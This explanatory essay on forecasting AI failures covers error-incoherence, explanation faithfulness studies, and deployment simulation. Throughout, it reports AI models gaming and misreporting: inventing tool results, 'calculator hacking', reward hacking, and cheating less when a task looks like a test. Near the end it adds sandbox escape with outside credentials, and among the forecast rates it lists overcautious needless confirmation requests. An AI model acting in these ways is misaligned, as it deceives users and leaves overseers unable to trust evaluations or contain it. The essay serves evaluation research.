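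$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}$$

Squared bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how widely the individual answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the total that comes from variance, added up over a set of questions:

$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{Variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{Error}_i}$$

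The measure is 0 if the model makes the same mistakes every time, and it approaches 1 if the model's average answer is right and its errors come only from random variation around that average.

The calculation is easiest to follow with the Brier score. Let $f$ be the list of probabilities the model gives to the possible answers in one run, $\hat f$ the average of those lists over many runs, and $y$ the list with a 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others. Then

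$$\mathbb{E}\,\|y - f\|^2 = \|y - \hat f\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\|\hat f - f\|^2$$

Suppose a model gives the right answer in 60% of runs and one particular wrong answer in the other 40%. Its average answer is (0.6, 0.4) and the target is (1, 0), so the squared bias is $0.4^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.32$. A right run lies 0.32 from the average and a wrong run lies 0.72 from it, so the variance is $0.6 \times 0.32 + 0.4 \times 0.72 = 0.48$. Variance makes up 60% of the total of 0.80. The same steps give the other rows of this table:

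| What the model does on the question | Error rate | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right in 60% of runs, otherwise one wrong answer | 40% | 0.32 | 0.48 | 60% |
| Right in 90% of runs, otherwise one wrong answer | 10% | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |
| Guesses evenly among four options | 75% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 50% |
| Always gives the same wrong answer | 100% | 2.00 | 0 | 0% |

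When a model chooses between only two answers, its error-incoherence equals its success rate. If its error rate falls from 40% to 10%, its error-incoherence rises from 60% to 90%, even though its variance has fallen by more than half. Its error-incoherence is then also far higher than that of a model that guesses at random. A rise in error-incoherence may therefore reflect nothing more than an improvement in accuracy.

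Failures don't become more random as a model grows if its errors are fixed on particular questions. A model that always fails the same 40 of 100 questions has an error-incoherence of zero, and this stays at zero after the model learns to answer 30 of them.

Error-incoherence can also fall as a model improves. Suppose a model always fails 10 questions and gets each of the other 90 wrong in 10% of runs. Its error-incoherence is 43%. If training cuts that 10% to 1%, error-incoherence drops to 8%, because the 10 fixed mistakes now make up a larger share of the error. Whether it rises or falls therefore depends on whether the model's occasional mistakes or its fixed ones decline faster.

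For multiple-choice questions, the paper's main graphs use cross-entropy, which penalizes a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer. Hägele and colleagues found the same patterns with both penalties, but cross-entropy gives more extreme results for a model that puts nearly all its probability on one answer in each run. Because cross-entropy averages logarithms, the "average answer" is almost identical to the most common one. If that answer is right, nearly all of the error counts as variance, even if the model is wrong 40% of the time.

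### Longer reasoning goes with more varied errors

Hägele and colleagues tested several reasoning models: Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family. Much stronger models have since replaced them. The researchers collected at least 30 answers to each question from two multiple-choice benchmarks, GPQA for science and MMLU for general knowledge.

Those 30 answers came from running ten versions of the prompt three times each, with different example questions in each version. Part of the measured variance therefore comes from changing the prompt. A company that always used the same prompt would see less variation, and one that knew how each prompt affected the model could predict some of what the study counts as variance.

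The researchers sorted the questions by how long the model reasoned about them on average, divided them into equal groups, and calculated error-incoherence for each group. Error-incoherence rose with reasoning length in every model family. Among the Qwen3 models, it rose in nearly the same way at every size, although the larger models made fewer errors.

The pattern also held for agents, whose error-incoherence was higher on tasks where they took more actions. The team ran its agents 30 times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, with a limit of 250 messages and one hour per run, and recorded which of a task's tests the finished code passed. For example, if the code passes a test in 21 of 30 runs, the squared bias for that test is $0.3^2 = 0.09$ and the variance is $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$, so error-incoherence is 70%. o3-mini's error-incoherence started lowest and rose most steeply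 with the number of actions, while o4-mini's started higher and rose less.

The safety questions covered topics such as whether a model would accept being switched off. In the multiple-choice version, the target was the answer labeled safe in the benchmark, and error-incoherence again rose with reasoning length. But the paper's overview of these results leaves out question sets with no noticeable trend, so the results are weaker evidence that the pattern is general. On one question about disconnection, chosen because its variance was among the highest, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between the two answers in almost every sample.

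The researchers also removed the answer options and let the models reply freely. They couldn't calculate bias for these replies because there was no single right answer to compare them with. Instead, they used a program that turns each reply into a list of numbers and gives similar replies similar lists, then measured how much the replies to each question varied. With few exceptions, the replies varied more when the reasoning was longer.

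A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique by the LessWrong writer RobertM, calls the length result trivial. The commenter argues that harder questions cause more mistakes and nothing suggests that consistent misbehaviour grows with difficulty, so variance must make up a larger share of the error. This assumes that mistakes are random, which is what the study set out to measure, and a model can also be wrong about a hard question in the same way every time. Models were less accurate on the questions they reasoned about longest, and in the two-answer case a higher error rate lowers error-incoherence. Error-incoherence still rose, so better accuracy can't explain the increase.

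Errors in the answer key may explain part of it. The calculation assumes that the key is always right. If the key is wrong about an easy question, a good model will give the same "wrong" answer in every run, which counts as bias. Good models make few other errors on easy questions, so a few mistakes in the key could make their errors on those questions look very consistent.

### Whether length is the cause

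Harder questions might cause both longer reasoning and more varied errors. To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split the answers to each GPQA question at the median length, and the runs on each SWE-bench task at the median number of actions. The longer halves had much higher error-incoherence but about the same average accuracy, so neither difficulty nor better performance explains the increase.

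Even if a model's answers vary more after longer reasoning, that doesn't show that long reasoning makes the model erratic. For many questions, a short argument can plausibly support only one or two of the options, while a long one can support any of them. Longer attempts would then end in more varied answers because of the question, whichever model was answering. A model may also reason for longer in the runs where it has got into difficulty.

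The experiments with reasoning budgets suggest that length is more of a symptom than a cause of error-incoherence. Developers can set how much a model reasons, for example from about 1,000 to 16,000 tokens for Claude Sonnet 4. If length caused error-incoherence, larger budgets should have increased it. Instead, they improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers think larger budgets may give models more chance to correct themselves, but the companies don't publish how the settings work. As a rough sign of self-correction, the team counted how often Qwen3 models wrote "Wait" in their reasoning. The count had no clear relation to error-incoherence on GPQA, and on MMLU a higher count went with higher error-incoherence.

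Averaging several attempts reduces variance much more reliably. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same, as the theory predicts. In the two-answer example with a 40% error rate, averaging eight attempts would cut the variance from 0.48 to 0.06 and error-incoherence from 60% to 16%. This works for questions, but an agent that has already sent an email or deleted a file usually can't undo the action and try again.

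### Mixed results for model size

The evidence on capability is much less clear. Hägele and colleagues gave MMLU questions to Qwen3 models of different sizes, up to 32 billion parameters, and grouped the questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Larger models had lower error-incoherence on the easiest questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence tended to rise with model size, though the researchers describe that trend as noisy.

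Bias and variance both shrank as the models grew, but on the hardest questions variance shrank more slowly. Suppose squared bias and variance each make up half of a small model's error, and a larger model halves the squared bias but removes only a quarter of the variance. The total error falls by 37.5%, but variance's share of it rises from 50% to 60%.

The problem with the ratio may affect this result. Accuracy improved fastest on the hardest questions, and when a model that varies between two answers goes from failing 80% of the time to failing 50%, its error-incoherence rises from 20% to 50% simply because it is more accurate. On the easiest questions the ratio fell even though the models improved, so the larger models' random errors there must have declined faster than their consistent ones.

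Two other model families gave similar results on MMLU, except that Llama 3's error-incoherence on the hardest questions did not rise with size. On both benchmarks, the length of a Qwen3 model's reasoning predicted its error-incoherence better than its size did.

Failures became more random with model size most clearly on an artificial task. Hägele and colleagues trained small models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that looks for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function in four dimensions. The program always moves 0.005 in the direction it calculates to be best. A model reads the current position as a string of digits, writes the next step in the same form, and repeats this 2,048 times. The researchers started each model from 4,096 positions and compared its final positions with the true lowest point. Larger models came closer, but bias fell much faster with size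 than variance did. The researchers conclude that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

These models ran at temperature 0, so the variance here comes from different starting positions, not from differences between identical runs. An observer with a copy of the model could predict every endpoint. The choice of target also favours high error-incoherence. A program that always moves 0.005 can't come to rest exactly on the lowest point, so the endpoints of even a perfect imitation would probably be scattered closely around it, with almost no bias and an error-incoherence near 100%.

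RobertM objects that the small models' bias comes from a lack of ability. A small model that gets stuck halfway down the bowl is not pursuing another goal. This seems right, and it also applies to the multiple-choice questions. Bias there shows that a model is consistently wrong, perhaps because of a misconception about chemistry.

### The dispute over the size results

The ICLR 2026 abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* reports that the effect of model size on incoherence depends on the task and experiment, and that larger, more capable models are more incoherent "in several settings". RobertM considers this selective, because error-incoherence stayed the same or fell with size in most of the experiments. Even for Gemma 3, one of his exceptions, it fell in four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest. He originally claimed that it fell in almost every experiment, but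 corrected this after a commenter pointed to results that didn't fit.

One of the researchers replied that the balance depends on how one weighs the experiments, since two of the three main settings, the artificial task and the 2023 survey, show a clear rise. But the survey contains no measured errors, and neither setting compares language models of different sizes on the same questions. The third setting does, and there the direction depends on how difficult the questions are. In their revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues fairly describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent and the length result as their most robust finding.

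### What "incoherent" means

The first version of the paper called its ratio simply "incoherence". In everyday English, an incoherent agent is confused or works against itself, and RobertM argues that the paper relied on this meaning to make its conclusions sound important. He imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. This model almost never makes a mistake, but it is almost perfectly "incoherent" because nearly 100% of its error is variance. By the same measure, a broken model that gives the same answer to everything is perfectly coherent.

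Another commenter on the critique notes that good players of some games choose their moves at random. In rock-paper-scissors, random play is the best defence against a clever opponent, but it would look highly incoherent if each move were scored against a single right answer. The measure isn't suited to such games, and Hägele and colleagues restricted it to tasks with a definite target, but the example shows that the measure has little to do with confusion.

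One of the researchers accepted much of this and proposed "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what the team had studied. The researcher listed two other things people might mean by coherence: how few errors a model makes, and whether the errors within one attempt fit together. The researcher also conceded that some of the writing had overstated what the results mean for superintelligence. The team then revised the blog post, and most of the current paper uses "error-incoherence", though the abstract and early sections still use the old word.

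The difference matters for long tasks. An agent could steadily pursue a foolish plan within each run but choose a different one every time. It would have high error-incoherence, but anyone who watched the first half of a run could still predict much of the second.

### From these tests to superintelligence

Hägele and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect varied failures. A language model that writes text or takes actions is a dynamical system, meaning that its state changes step by step according to a rule. They argue that systems which steadily optimize a fixed goal are "measure zero" among all dynamical systems. Roughly, a system picked at random has no chance of being one, just as a random number between 0 and 1 has no chance of being exactly 0.5.

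RobertM answers with an argument he got from Claude Opus 4.5. Systems that write grammatical English or do arithmetic are also measure zero among all possible systems, yet language models do both, because developers train them rather than picking systems at random. One of the researchers agreed and said this was the point, since every useful property takes work. But AI companies are working very hard on agents that can pursue a goal through a long task. The measure-zero argument therefore doesn't show which side is right on the disputed question of whether training will make an agent a reliable optimizer before or after it gives the agent the right goal.

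The researchers also make a better argument, which is that noise builds up over a long sequence of actions unless something corrects it, and actions in the world are often irreversible. This fits the results on length. How far it applies to a future agent depends on how good that agent is at noticing and repairing its own mistakes, which developers are also trying to improve.

Hägele and colleagues take their results as evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody intended. Their example is an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry. RobertM thinks the experiments provide almost no evidence about superintelligent systems, because they tested far weaker models on questions where a wrong answer gained the model nothing. He also says the paper largely ignores AIs that hide their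 aims. The researcher replies that such an AI would count as high bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome people don't want, and that trends measured across small models have often held for much larger ones.

The reply about hidden aims is correct as a definition but doesn't help with measurement. An AI that behaves well whenever it detects a possible test would show little error of either sort during testing. Any errors it made would be ordinary slips, so its error-incoherence would be high until it acted differently.

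If developers train a model towards the wrong objective, for example by rewarding code that passes the tests instead of code that works, a more capable model will pursue that objective more reliably. Hägele and colleagues expect the resulting bias to account for most of the model's error as its other errors disappear. They believe their own tasks had no such flaw, so their experiments don't show how common the flaw is elsewhere.

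Incoherence does not make a powerful agent safe, either. A commenter on the 2023 essay rewrites it from the point of view of an amoeba, which reasons that humans are too much of a hot mess to be a threat, even though people routinely kill amoebas with soap and bleach, mostly without noticing.

### Predicting fixed and varying failures

A company can find an agent's consistent mistakes in past runs and send those cases to a person. If the agent instead fails at random on 1% of all customer requests, the company can plan for about 80 to 120 failures in 10,000 requests, but it can't use past runs to work out which customers to warn.

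However, an agent can become much easier to predict even as its error-incoherence rises. When its error rate on a task falls from 40% to 10%, its error-incoherence rises from 60% to 90%. But for someone who knows its true success rate, the average Brier score of the best forecast of the next run falls from 0.24 to 0.09. (These scores are half the variances in the table, which counts the miss on both answers.) The variance itself is therefore more useful to a forecaster than error-incoherence.

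Given the results on length, short tasks will mostly reveal an agent's fixed mistakes, and a company that tests only on short tasks may underestimate how much the agent's failures vary on long ones. Finding rare failures takes many more runs than researchers usually make. A mistake that occurs once in 1,000 runs has a 97% chance of not appearing in 30.

Stopping an agent that is taking longer than usual on a task would probably not prevent many failures, because longer attempts at the same task in the study were about as accurate as shorter ones. But at least among the multiple-choice questions, models did worse on the ones they reasoned about longest on average.

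Some failures that vary between runs may have causes that an observer could learn to recognise. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, a response on LessWrong, distinguishes agents that lose track of an early instruction, agents that never look for information they need, and agents whose values are wrong for the situation. It predicts that lost instructions cause most of the variation in long runs, and proposes repeating the instruction just before the crucial decision to see whether the failure disappears. If it does, an overseer who can see how much text has followed the instruction could predict many failures that look random in a list of passes and fails.

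## Forecasts checked against what models did

Repeating a lost instruction tests a guess about what caused a failure. If a person or model predicts the effect beforehand, it also tests how well they predict. Researchers have used thousands of such forecasts to measure how well people and models predict a language model's answers. OpenAI has made broader forecasts of how often a new model would misbehave in ordinary use, and compared them with what the model did after release.

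### Predicting what an edit will change

Counterfactual simulatability is the degree to which a predictor can tell how a model would respond to a changed input. The predictor sees the original input and the model's response, then forecasts the response to an edited version. To find out whether an explanation of the model's behaviour is any use, a researcher collects the forecast twice, as *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) sets out:

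$$\hat y'_1 = P(x, y, x'), \qquad \hat y'_2 = P(x, y, e, x')$$

Here $P$ is the predictor, $x$ the original input, $y$ the model's response to it, $x'$ the edited input and $e$ the explanation. If the second forecasts are right more often, the explanation is useful, even if nobody knows what happened inside the model.

Earlier tests mostly used narrow settings, such as a hint that the researchers had planted in the prompt. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, present CHIVE, a system that finds odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and works out what triggers it. It has four steps:

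1. A target model answers each of several thousand prompts 30 times at temperature 1. Most prompts come from WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT.
2. An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and picks out unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them.
3. The investigator edits the prompt in 5 to 15 different ways and collects new answers each time. Another model counts how often the behaviour still occurs.
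4. A judge model scores how well these experiments support the investigator's explanation.

An investigator asked Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, to explain some animation code. Its function `randomNum(max, min)` multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by `max`, rounds down and adds `min`. With the values 10 and 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 answers, for example by saying that it ended at 9. After the investigator renamed `max` and `min` to `a` and `b`, the error appeared in only 1 of 30. It appeared in about 57% of answers with the names `upper` and `lower`, and in about 20% with `range` and `offset`. Gemma had evidently relied on what the names suggest rather than on the arithmetic. Someone who knows this can make a fair guess about how Gemma would do with untested names, such as `high` and `low`.

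Karvonen and colleagues turn each experiment into a claim that a particular edit changes how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They count the claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. They drop claims with changes in between, because frequencies measured on 30 answers are imprecise. This makes the test easier, since the predictor never has to judge an edit with a moderate effect.

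They also filtered out behaviour they didn't think anyone could predict. In some stories, for example, the main character's name changed from Sarah to Anna after a trivial change of wording. Only 1,294 of the 4,433 claims about Gemma survived the filters and the balancing of true and false claims. The main results therefore describe behaviour with a clear and stable cause, and leave out the kind of instability that makes two nearly identical runs of an agent diverge. However, scores on all 4,433 claims were only a few points lower.

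Claude Opus 4.8, given only the conversation and the claim, scored 0.81 at rating edits that mattered above edits that didn't. Guessing would score 0.5. GPT-5.5 scored 0.82 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.79. A strong model can therefore often predict how an edit will affect a weaker model without running the experiment.

### Tools that read a model's internal state

Karvonen and colleagues then gave the predictor access to Gemma's activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes each token. They tried three tools. An activation oracle is a model that answers questions about activations, a natural-language autoencoder describes them in words, and a sparse autoencoder breaks them down into features with short labels. Other researchers had used all three to uncover secrets they had deliberately trained into a model.

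None of the tools helped. Opus scored 0.814 without them and between 0.808 and 0.812 with them. Gemini's score fell from 0.79 to 0.65 with the natural-language autoencoder.

The tools usually detected both what the edit changed and the behaviour, but hardly ever the link between them. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions included that causal link for only 3 of 479 true claims. In one case, a user asked what goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel named "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions were full of references to famous streamers, so the predictor concluded that Gemma had come up with a celebrity's name on its own and that changing the default would make no difference. Without the descriptions, the predictor had leaned towards the right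 answer.

This result is much worse than the one in Sokoban, where MuZero's plans came from the same search that chose its moves. A list of the topics a language model is representing doesn't have that connection to what it will write.

The predictors could only read the activations, not change them or the prompt. In practice, anyone with access to the model could run the edit instead, and a whole investigation costs only about two dollars. Karvonen and colleagues therefore present the test as a stand-in for questions that no edit can settle, such as whether a model suspected it was being tested without saying so. There is less reason to trust a tool on such questions if it can't explain a behaviour whose cause is known.

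### Training a model to predict itself

The same experiments can serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and the about 50 times larger Qwen3.5-397B, on roughly 37,000 and 40,000 claims, respectively, about their own behaviour. For each claim, the model received one of its earlier conversations and had to predict whether a given edit would have changed its response.

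They then tested the models on hints, which had played no part in the training. In one test, a user describes a personal dispute and says who they think is in the wrong. In the other, an exam question comes with a hint such as a professor's opinion. The model has to say whether it would have answered differently without the hint. The table gives the share of correct replies, calculated from the published error rates:

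| Model whose answers are predicted | Kind of hint | Itself, untrained | Itself, trained | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | User's opinion | 50% | 86.5% | 77.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | Exam hint | 50% | 65% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | User's opinion | 50% | 55.5% | 64.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Exam hint | 59% | 72% | 79.5% |

Before training, the small model classified almost every hint as having mattered and the large one classified almost none that way, so neither could reliably tell which hints had mattered. Both improved with training, although the large model barely improved on users' opinions. On new CHIVE claims, the trained models scored within 0.03 of Opus.

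Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on claims about themselves and on claims about each other, to test whether a model knows things about itself that an outsider can't. In both cases, the other model did as well as the model the claims were about. The improvement therefore seems to come from studying records of past behaviour, which an overseer can do just as well with a separate model.

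Training the models to explain their behaviour in words worked less well. The explanations helped weak predictors, but they were confident, specific and often wrong, which made strong predictors less accurate.

### What a model's own explanations are worth

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reach a more favourable conclusion. They asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, for yes-or-no judgments such as whether a patient has heart disease, along with an explanation. Five other models then predicted the judgment on a similar case that differed in one or two details. The study covers 7,000 such pairs and measures how much of the predictors' error the explanation removes:

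$$\text{gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

where $A$ is the share of correct predictions. If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the explanation has removed 9 of the 30 points of error, a gain of 30%. The models' explanations achieved gains of 11% to 37%.

Mayne and colleagues also swapped each explanation for one by a different model that had given the same answer. The model's own explanation was more useful by 1.7 to 4.3 points, which they take as evidence of self-knowledge. The advantage is small, but it appeared in all five model families. These results may differ from the CHIVE results because the tasks were different. A judgment about a patient depends on a short list of facts, and an explanation can list the ones that mattered. Explaining why a model misread a function or invented a channel name is much harder.

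Between about 6% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predictors. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should drive on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to drive on and cited a principle of not taking active measures. Anyone who believed that explanation would have expected it to drive on again when the researchers swapped the men and women, but it chose to swerve.

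Some forecast errors are unavoidable because a model can answer the same question differently each time. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that a model's explanations can vary too, and argues against judging them from single runs. Mayne and colleagues reran two models many times to see how much this variation mattered. Someone who always knew the model's most likely answer would have achieved a gain of 78% for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B. The actual gains were about 35%, so most of the remaining error had other causes.

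The reasoning a model writes before answering can also leave out the main cause of its answer. Karvonen and colleagues describe a version of Qwen3-8B that had to choose two television shows from a list of 14 and always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, which was listed first. Its reasoning mentioned that the show was a big hit. When the investigator moved the show to the end of the list, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 answers.

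People seem to benefit less from explanations than models do. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Accuracy rose from 61.4% without an explanation to 63.4% with one, about 15 more correct answers out of 700, which could be chance. The volunteers' average confidence, on a scale of 1 to 5, rose from 3.21 to 4.38. The students who watched the spacecraft also felt better informed without predicting much better.

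When Hong and Roth used models as predictors, explanations raised accuracy by about 30 points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. Part of this gain probably has little to do with understanding. The models could decline to guess, and on one set of questions the weaker one started at 40.5%, below the 50% expected from coin flips, so the explanations may partly have made it more willing to answer. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) also warns that model predictors can bypass an explanation, perhaps by working out the answer themselves. Tests with model predictors are therefore a poor guide to how much an explanation will help a human supervisor.

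### The effect of the target's capability

These studies give mixed evidence on whether more capable models are harder to predict, which they weren't designed to measure. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations became steadily more useful with size across six Qwen 3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The commercial models showed no clear trend, which suggests that size stops mattering once a model is moderately capable. The Qwen trend shows only how much the explanations help, not how predictable the models are overall.

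Karvonen and colleagues report that more capable models produced fewer behaviours with a concrete cause. On WildChat prompts, 37% of the claims about Qwen3-8B survived the filters, compared with 27% for Qwen3.5-397B. On conversations from an automated safety-testing tool, the figures were 56% and 44%. A likely reason is that simple blunders, such as trusting a misleading name, are among the first to disappear as models improve, and the odd behaviour that remains is harder to trace to one cause. Part of the gap may also come from how the researchers balanced true and false claims.

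However, the larger model was not much harder to predict when the cause was vague. On the claims that the filter for concrete causes removed, Opus scored 0.82 for the small Qwen model and 0.81 for the large one. In the hint tests, Opus did worse with the large model, especially on users' opinions. It identified 32% of the cases in which the opinion had changed the large model's verdict, compared with 67% for the small one. Opus may have missed more of these cases because it treated the large model as capable enough to reach the same verdict without the opinion.

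Opus 4.8 is more capable than either Qwen model. None of these comparisons tests a predictor weaker than its target, which is the case Vinge's Principle is about.

### Replaying conversations before a release

A company about to release a model mostly wants to know how often the model will misbehave across millions of conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) introduces Deployment Simulation, a method for forecasting these rates. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues present the full study in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

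The method starts with recent conversations between ChatGPT users and the current model. OpenAI removes identifying information, cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and has the new model write the next response. A grader model checks the response for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven are types of harmful content, such as harassment or encouraging self-harm, and most of the other nine are ways of misleading the user, such as inventing the results of a search. If 20 in 100,000 responses contain harassment, the forecast for the released model is the same rate. After the release, the same grader checks real conversations with the new model.

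The study drew on about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. Some conversations supplied the messages to replay, and others supplied the real rates for comparison. Williams and colleagues made their forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect, but the test on GPT-5.4 was stricter. The team registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release, then made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20. That was after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results, so nobody could have adjusted the forecasts to fit. The team later corrected two errors in the figures it compared the method with, and both changes made the method look worse.

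### How close the forecasts came

Across 60 combinations of model and type of misbehaviour, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI reports that the median error was a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a forecast with that error would be 15 or about 6.7 in 100,000.

A forecaster can get most of this correlation just by knowing which kinds of misbehaviour are common, because some are over 100 times as common as others. The simulation's correlation for GPT-5.4, calculated from the published rates, is about 0.88. Reusing the rates of the previous model, GPT-5.2, gives about 0.87.

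The simulation was good at predicting the direction of large changes. Over three releases, the rates of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases, and the simulation got the direction right in 12. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that have caused trouble before, got 7 right. For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the usual test 9 times, so neither did much better than chance.

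Predicting the rates themselves was harder. These are some of the figures for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 responses:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2's rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing or misreporting tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
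| Presenting facts that its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation came closer than the old rate in the first three rows and was further off in the last three. Williams and colleagues found that the simulation did better in 11 of all 20 categories, but that its average score was no better than that of assuming nothing would change (p = 0.66).

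The simulation's forecast was more accurate than the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Companies most need to know about these categories, but the comparison is bound to favour the simulation because it leaves out the cases in which "no change" was nearly right. Before a release, a company also can't tell which rates will change, only where the simulation forecasts a large change. By the published figures, the simulation forecast a large change in eight categories for GPT-5.4, and it was more accurate than the old rate in four of them. A forecast of a large change is therefore a good reason to investigate, but the forecast rate itself is not yet reliable.

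### The miss on calculator hacking

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser tool as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. The actual rate was 21 times the forecast.

To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. The model and the users' messages were the same as in real use, so any difference in the rates had to come from the replay. Such differences explained most of the largest errors, including this one. With a perfect replay, the worst error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main problem was that it generated the replayed responses with different software from the software that serves real users, and says it has since fixed this.

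That is encouraging for OpenAI, which controls both systems. But it also means that the rate of a behaviour can depend heavily on the software around a model. A company that runs the same model with its own scaffold and tools can't assume that OpenAI's forecasts apply to its system.

Errors caused by changes in what people ask were smaller. Rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, though OpenAI was also adjusting its instructions to the models during that time. Williams and colleagues think replaying only the most recent conversations would help.

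The simulation can also reveal misbehaviour that nobody has thought to look for. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the team found that an automated search through simulated conversations would have detected it before release. This is only one case, found in retrospect, and the behaviour was fairly common.

### Long runs, simulated tools and rare failures

The simulation generates one response per conversation. In early experiments with chats, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. But an agent may make hundreds of tool calls in a run, and each result affects what it does next. A rare behaviour is also more likely to appear at least once in a long run. If responses were independent, a behaviour that occurs in 35 of 100,000 responses would appear in about 7% of runs with 200 responses.

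Tools are a further problem, because an unreleased agent that repeats a user's task on live systems might do the damage that the forecast is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model simulate the tools' replies. They tried this on about 120,000 runs of coding agents inside OpenAI. The simulating model had access to the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool replies, and network services that it could read but not alter.

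To test how realistic the simulation was, they showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated ending to the same run and asked which was real. It chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% with them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This is a good result, but a realistic ending is not necessarily an accurate forecast. GPT-5.4 also simulated the tools, so it may have missed flaws that another judge would have noticed. However, when GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding runs, it misbehaved at rates close to the real ones.

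OpenAI says that the method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, there is about a 10% chance that it appears at least once in a million replays, and a company would need about 30 million replays to raise that chance to 95%. Once in 10 million may still be too often for a failure such as an agent deleting a customer's database.

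Outsiders don't have access to the developer's conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from 2023 and 2024 in the public WildChat dataset. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, which is surprisingly low for data that old.

### When a model recognises a test

A forecast based on tests assumes that the model will behave the same way in real use, but a model that can recognise a test may behave differently.

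Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete conversations and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, 5.1% of simulated ones, and 99% to 100% of those from six groups of conventional tests. The conventional tests were easy to recognize because they contained obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file named solution.py.

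A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted. In tests for scheming, GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned a safety test in 27% of runs, compared with 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones. Replaying real conversations therefore removes most of the clues, at least in chats. But this measure misses any suspicion that doesn't appear in the written reasoning.

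*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026) reported that Anthropic's latest models, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, had voiced suspicion of being in a test more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. In more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of cases, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Mythos 5.2 may be much better behaved, but part of the drop may have come from it noticing that the scenarios were tests.

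A small experiment suggests that the second possibility is real. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that the two are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so results for Fable are relevant to Mythos. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, posted on LessWrong, peralice (2026) reports that Fable cheated on a task in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1, with rates of 57% and 53%. peralice calls the comparison very tentative because the work took a couple of days and covered only one task.

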